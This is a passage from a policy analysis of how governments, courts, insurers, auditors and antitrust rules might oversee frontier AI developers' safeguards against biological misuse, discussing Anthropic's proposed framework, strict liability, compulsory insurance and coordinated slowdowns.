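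This seems plausible for a company that claims to run a biological classifier and doesn't. The FTC has largely stopped bringing cases over what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. A case based on the accord itself would be much harder to build, because a company that only said it believed it should do something hasn't clearly promised to do it. The December commitments would give the agency a stronger basis for a case.

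The FTC would also have to show that a false statement mattered to customers, and many customers don't choose a chatbot for its protection against bioterrorism. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can impose an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. This kind of enforcement would pose little risk to a company that never promised strong safeguards.

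### Who can stop a release?

No current American rule requires a developer to show that its safeguards against biological misuse are strong enough before it releases a model. California's SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a fine if a company breaks its own framework, but it gives the state no power to block or withdraw the model. New York and Illinois impose similar duties to disclose and report, and Illinois also requires audits, but neither state's law appears to let it block or withdraw a model.

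The US government can sometimes stop access to a model by other means. In June 2026, it imposed an export control that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after their release. The government never explained the order publicly, and the case does not show what would make it act over weak biological safeguards.

The European Commission has the clearest power over AI developers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require a developer to add safeguards if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Where necessary, it can also make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can act before an attack happens, but developers don't need its approval before release, so a model could be on sale for some time before officials have the evidence to act. Any order would also apply only to the European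 market.

Suppose a large American developer protects a new model with refusals alone, although the model outscores virologists on written tests. If the company's framework calls for nothing more, the company can comply with SB 53 by publishing the framework and following it. Under the White House accord, its auditor could truthfully report that the controls operate as intended. Federal officials could ask to test the model before release, and the company could refuse. The Commission could later order the company to withdraw the model in Europe, but if the weights were public, people would already have copies.

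## What could public oversight do that firms cannot, and where could it fail?

Supporters of stronger rules want an American agency that can stop the release of a model with weak safeguards. They also expect a public body to set binding rules for every domestic developer at once, use secret intelligence, inspect and penalise firms, and decide in advance which events should trigger action. The details of a law would determine how much of this it achieves, and one of the most complete drafts comes from a company it would regulate.

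### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June, alongside the essay in which Amodei called for an agency like the aviation regulator. Its proposed rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would have to test its models for four dangers, including biological weapons, publish a summary of the results, and report on its overall risks every six months. It would also have to tell the agency within 15 days about any theft of a model's weights, including thefts that hurt nobody, which California doesn't require companies to report.

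Within six months of the law passing, each company would have to start bringing in an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, question the company about its safeguards and publish a review. The review would cover whether the company had hidden too much from the public.

Anthropic is less definite about who could stop a release, and gives legislators a set of options. An agency could act in any of these cases:

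- The company hasn't produced the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was biased or unqualified, or had too little time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

It could then impose fines, forbid further releases until the company had fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

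One way to prevent the agency from abusing its power would be to bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. But if government experts thought a model was dangerous and the company and its evaluator disagreed, the experts could do nothing unless they found fault with the evaluation. Requiring the agency to go to court for each remedy, which Anthropic also suggests, seems a better protection because officials could still present their own evidence.

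On 30 November Amodei went further and asked for a power to block the training of some models as well as their release, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.

### Binding every competitor

Anthropic plans to try that wait on its own for 14 days, much less time than Amodei wants the law to require. A firm can apparently accept a longer delay when its rivals must accept it too, which is the best argument for a law. Amodei adds that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments.

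Companies can sometimes persuade rivals to adopt responsible practices without a law. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that when recruits choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done this. This probably works for practices that researchers notice and care about, but it won't do much to change a developer that hires other kinds of people.

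A law could also leave out some developers of dangerous models. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt a start-up with a very capable model but modest revenue and spending, and American law would not reach some foreign developers. Attackers could use models from either. Anthropic expects dangerous models to become cheaper to train and suggests that legislators may eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. Such a threshold would cover capable start-ups, but somebody would have to test small companies' models to find out which ones the law covered.

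### What only governments know

Intelligence agencies may know which groups are seeking pathogens and what those groups still lack. Developers can't collect this information themselves, and it could help them decide which requests to block. But officials can share it without regulating anyone, and they have already done some of this through voluntary testing. Developers also see conversations that governments don't.

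Classified information matters more when officials want to overrule a company, but outsiders then can't check the officials' reasoning. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Anthropic maintained the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rested on a misunderstanding about a possible jailbreak. The commerce secretary's letter lifting the order referred to "diversion risks". Access to classified information is therefore a good reason for officials and firms to stay in close contact, but a weaker reason to give officials broad power over releases.

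### Inspections and fines

A company can stop inviting an auditor, but a public inspector can insist on seeing the records. Inspectors could check whether a classifier is running, whether anyone reads its alerts and who can access a model's weights. They would find it harder to judge whether the classifier is strict enough, because there is no agreement on how much uplift is too much.

Fines also have to be large enough to change a firm's decision. In the earlier example of two firms, safeguards would cost the profit-seeking firm $50 million a year and save it $20 million if its rival has none, so it gains $30 million by going without. If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of catching it each year, the fine must exceed $120 million to outweigh that gain. California's maximum is only $1 million per violation. Anthropic wants penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with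 repeated violations, and those could be large enough.

Companies can fake reports more easily than safeguards. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law while keeping its main safety policy separate. An agency that only reads reports would have little advantage over the public.

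### Triggers agreed in advance

Panjabi, who was the White House's top biosecurity official, argues for deciding in advance what should prompt action. In 2023 he learned that H5N1 bird flu had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed to treat sustained spread between people as the sign of an emergency. Hospital data from the area showed no unusual number of cases, so he advised against alerting the president.

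Panjabi wants similar triggers for AI and biology, each paired with a measure:

| Warning sign | Measure |
|---|---|
| Somebody without advanced training uses AI to solve laboratory problems that used to require an expert's judgment | Independent evaluators attack models before release |
| Somebody orders a dangerous AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing tools for biological design software |
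| Proof emerges that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories, and on machines that make DNA |

Most of these measures would be more useful if they were in place before the warning sign appeared. Evaluators can't notice that a novice has overcome a hard problem unless they are already testing, and a watermark doesn't help if developers add it after the order has gone through.

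Developers already set their own triggers, which are the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A company couldn't reword a public trigger on its own, as Anthropic did with its higher weapons threshold in 2026. But a public trigger would have the same problem with evidence. Officials could recognise an order for a dangerous sequence fairly easily, but the other two signs depend on laboratory trials that are slow and hard to interpret. An agency would need to choose a figure, such as the 15-point gain in success that METR offered as an example, and accept that it might be wrong.

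### Is software the wrong thing to control?

Some critics think any rule for AI models regulates the wrong thing. *AI Biorisk*, an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that software is a form of knowledge and spreads the way knowledge does. It says that anyone planning mass murder will ignore a licensing rule. A government trying to keep dangerous tools from such a person would have to remove open models, scientific data and ordinary programming tools from the internet, which the essay says would require censorship like China's. It also argues that a computing threshold wouldn't help for long, because later models do the same work with less computing power. The essay recommends controlling physical things instead, through rules on DNA orders, exports of synthesis machines and customers of remotely operated laboratories.

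This is a strong argument against promising that a law would permanently keep capable models from attackers. It is weaker against duties for a few large companies, because officials can enforce those without policing the internet, and the essay accepts that legitimate businesses would mostly comply. Such duties would delay attackers' access by perhaps half a year, until open-weight models catch up. The essay also argued that a model trained on internet text was unlikely to add much to what was already online. That argument is much less convincing now that models have outscored virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

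The case for physical controls has held up, and the heads of the leading AI companies asked for compulsory DNA screening in 2026. Governments may still need to regulate models too, because screening and a good classifier might each stop an order that the other would miss.

### Rules for the wrong danger

In 2023, experts warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy", and some wanted to ban open-weight models. Early the next year, studies by RAND and OpenAI found that chatbots gave a would-be attacker little or no benefit. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, a 2024 paper from the technology think tank ITIF, concluded from this that a ban would have held back innovation without addressing the real risks.

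Those studies tested much older models, and developers can no longer rule the danger out. ITIF's description of the risk is out of date, but its warning about timing is still partly right. Hacking did more than biology to change minds in Washington in 2026, and a law written in 2023 around pathogens might not have covered it.

A law can name who must test and who may act, and leave the tests themselves to an agency so that they are easier to update. Anthropic proposes that the agency review at least once a year which companies the law covers. That works only if officials do the reviews. The American guidance on DNA screening was also meant to be easy to update, but officials took 13 years to do it.

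### Too few staff, too little time

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The FDA worked under a similar deadline until 1962.

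If legislators dropped the deadline, an understaffed agency could delay harmless models for months. It would be better to fund enough reviewers, perhaps through fees like those drug companies pay the FDA. The institute counts only about five frontier developers in the United States, so the agency would not have to be huge. It would still need to compete with the developers for people who understand both AI and biology.

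Even a well-staffed agency couldn't rewrite its rules each time someone found a jailbreak. It would do better to require developers to fix serious weaknesses within a few days, and to check that they did, than to prescribe how a classifier should work.

### What does a firm gain by asking for rules?

Public oversight could fail if AI firms shape the rules to keep out competitors. When Trump heard AI executives call for regulation, he asked when business leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* answers with economist George Stigler's argument, made half a century ago, that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to drug companies designing an approval process for generic medicines so expensive that no generics reach the market.

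Anthropic would gain from the rules it proposes. It already does much of what they require, so its rivals would face most of the new costs. A written procedure would also protect it from improvised orders by an administration with which it has been in open conflict. In March 2026 the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation normally kept for firms tied to foreign adversaries. A federal judge later paused the designation. Rules could also hurt makers of open-weight models, who would struggle to show that their safeguards still work after release.

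Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. Anthropic wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules, and it opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. A firm seeking legal protection would ask for the opposite of both. The thresholds also exempt small companies, which weakens the comparison with generic medicines. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei has said that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies".

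A rule can be sensible and also benefit the company that proposes it. The best protection against regulatory capture is probably to look hardest at the clauses that would weaken oversight of that company, such as the option that stops the agency from using its own judgment.

### The cost to medicine

A regulator could also be too cautious about biology, as the FDA has sometimes been about drugs. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he fears that a flood of AI-designed candidates could overwhelm it.

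Yet his company's proposals don't require the agency to consider the research that a block would prevent. The grounds for action include a significant risk of catastrophe but don't mention lost benefits. A law could require the agency to weigh both, although nobody has good estimates of either.

Private firms also block legitimate users, as when Anthropic's own block on Fable 5 shut out medical students. Each developer now vets biologists separately, and some laboratories wait months for access. Honest researchers might lose less time if one public agency vetted each laboratory and every developer accepted the result. The agency could also check applicants against intelligence that companies can't see.

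### Strict liability

A government could hold developers strictly liable for attacks that their models helped with, instead of approving models. This would address the problem of developers not paying for that harm, and give them a reason to look for safeguards that no court or regulator had thought of.

Strict liability does little if the developer can't pay the damages or nobody can trace the attack to its model. It could also make developers too cautious with honest biologists, because a firm would pay for the harm its model did but wouldn't earn most of the value of the cures it helped biologists find. Amodei prefers liability for negligence, but he doesn't think liability alone is enough and wants regulation as well.

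*Be It Enacted*, a later proposal from Hyperdimensional, the newsletter that objected to controls on software, relies more on the courts. It would add disclosure duties for large developers to existing liability law and bar several kinds of state AI law for three years. That would be a reasonable way to learn from small accidents, but a court can't act on an epidemic until people have fallen ill.

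### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can make a firm pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. An insurer that would have to pay for an attack can charge more for weak safeguards, inspect the developer, or refuse to cover it. But insurance also reduces a firm's own reason to be careful, since the insurer covers the losses. Trout finds that some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or required only paperwork.

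Some scholars present insurance mainly as a way to deal with judgment-proof firms, which lack the assets to pay the damages they owe. Trout started with that view but changed his mind about the biggest developers. Companies such as Google and Microsoft had assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025, so a $20 billion bill wouldn't have ruined them, although it might well have ruined many start-ups. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion then and has grown enormously since, so it could probably survive such a bill now too.

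But Trout chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and a severe epidemic could cost far more.

Trout thinks the race for market share distorts developers' decisions more than limited assets do. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. An insurer has less reason to care who wins the race. Trout therefore proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they own together. No developer could then shop around for a laxer insurer, and each would have a stake in the others' safety. He would ban insurers wholly owned by the one company they cover.

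In the earlier example, suppose the profit-seeking firm, which can lose at most $20 billion, must also carry $20 billion of insurance at a price that fully reflects its safeguards. It now counts $40 billion of the $100 billion loss. Safeguards save it $40 million a year if its rival has none, which is less than their $50 million cost, but $72 million if its rival already has them. The insurance requirement therefore gives this firm a financial reason to adopt safeguards only if its rival already has them.

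All this assumes that the insurer can price the risk. Trout draws on nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics as examples of catastrophes that insurers have tried to price. For biological misuse of AI, insurers would have no claims to learn from and would depend on the same unclear evidence as everyone else.

### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed another mix of public and private oversight in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the required results, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw licences from those that failed.

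Every developer would need a regulator, so careful firms would have less to fear from rivals that skip safeguards. Private regulators could also verify companies' claims about themselves, and might hire experts and change their methods faster than a public agency.

Developers might choose whichever private regulator asked the least of them. Anthropic calls the equivalent problem with evaluators "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and that the industry pay them from a common fund. Similar precautions would help with private regulators, but would remove much of the competition that is supposed to improve them. There may also be too few frontier developers to support a real market. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, at this scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than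 building a private industry from nothing.

The government would also have to say what result it wanted. It could not tell a regulator to keep uplift below a certain level without knowing how to measure it.

### Assessors inside the companies

Two developers have given outside organizations access without a law requiring it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a defined scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

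Such assessors can check company claims that outsiders otherwise could not. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying they can see "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it describes. For biological misuse, they could check whether staff act on a classifier's alerts and whether exemptions go only to properly vetted laboratories.

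In practice, the access seems to be narrower than an employee's. Thezvi says both companies have done something valuable but have held back to protect their intellectual property. The comparison with banks also overstates the assessors' independence, since a bank examiner answers to a public authority and the bank can't remove them. AI assessors need the developer's agreement, and the least careful developers are the least likely to invite them.

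Critics also question the assessors' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. This tie doesn't show that METR's reports are biased, but a law could require evaluators to disclose such connections, as Anthropic proposes.

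### May competitors agree to be careful?

Developers could set joint standards through the Frontier Model Forum. This would reduce undercutting among members, but it wouldn't make them pay for harm to strangers or bind a company that stays out.

American competition law complicates agreements between AI firms to slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat one as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of the risk. In December 2024, officials withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of an investigation may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation.

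On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. Within hours, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Earlier that year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

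Competition officials were sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI developers collaborating on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law left enough room for safety work and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

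Developers may not need much of an exemption from competition law to cooperate against biological misuse. In 2014, competition authorities said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking the law. Warning a rival about a new jailbreak or a banned customer looks similar, and Anthropic has already warned other AI companies about an operator it banned. An agreement to withhold models until they have a certain classifier would be legally riskier, because it would affect what competitors sell and when. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when its rivals' models can reach the market.

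Developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific joint plan in advance, but its approval wouldn't stop customers or smaller rivals from suing. If a law required all developers to adopt the same safeguard, they wouldn't need to agree on it among themselves.
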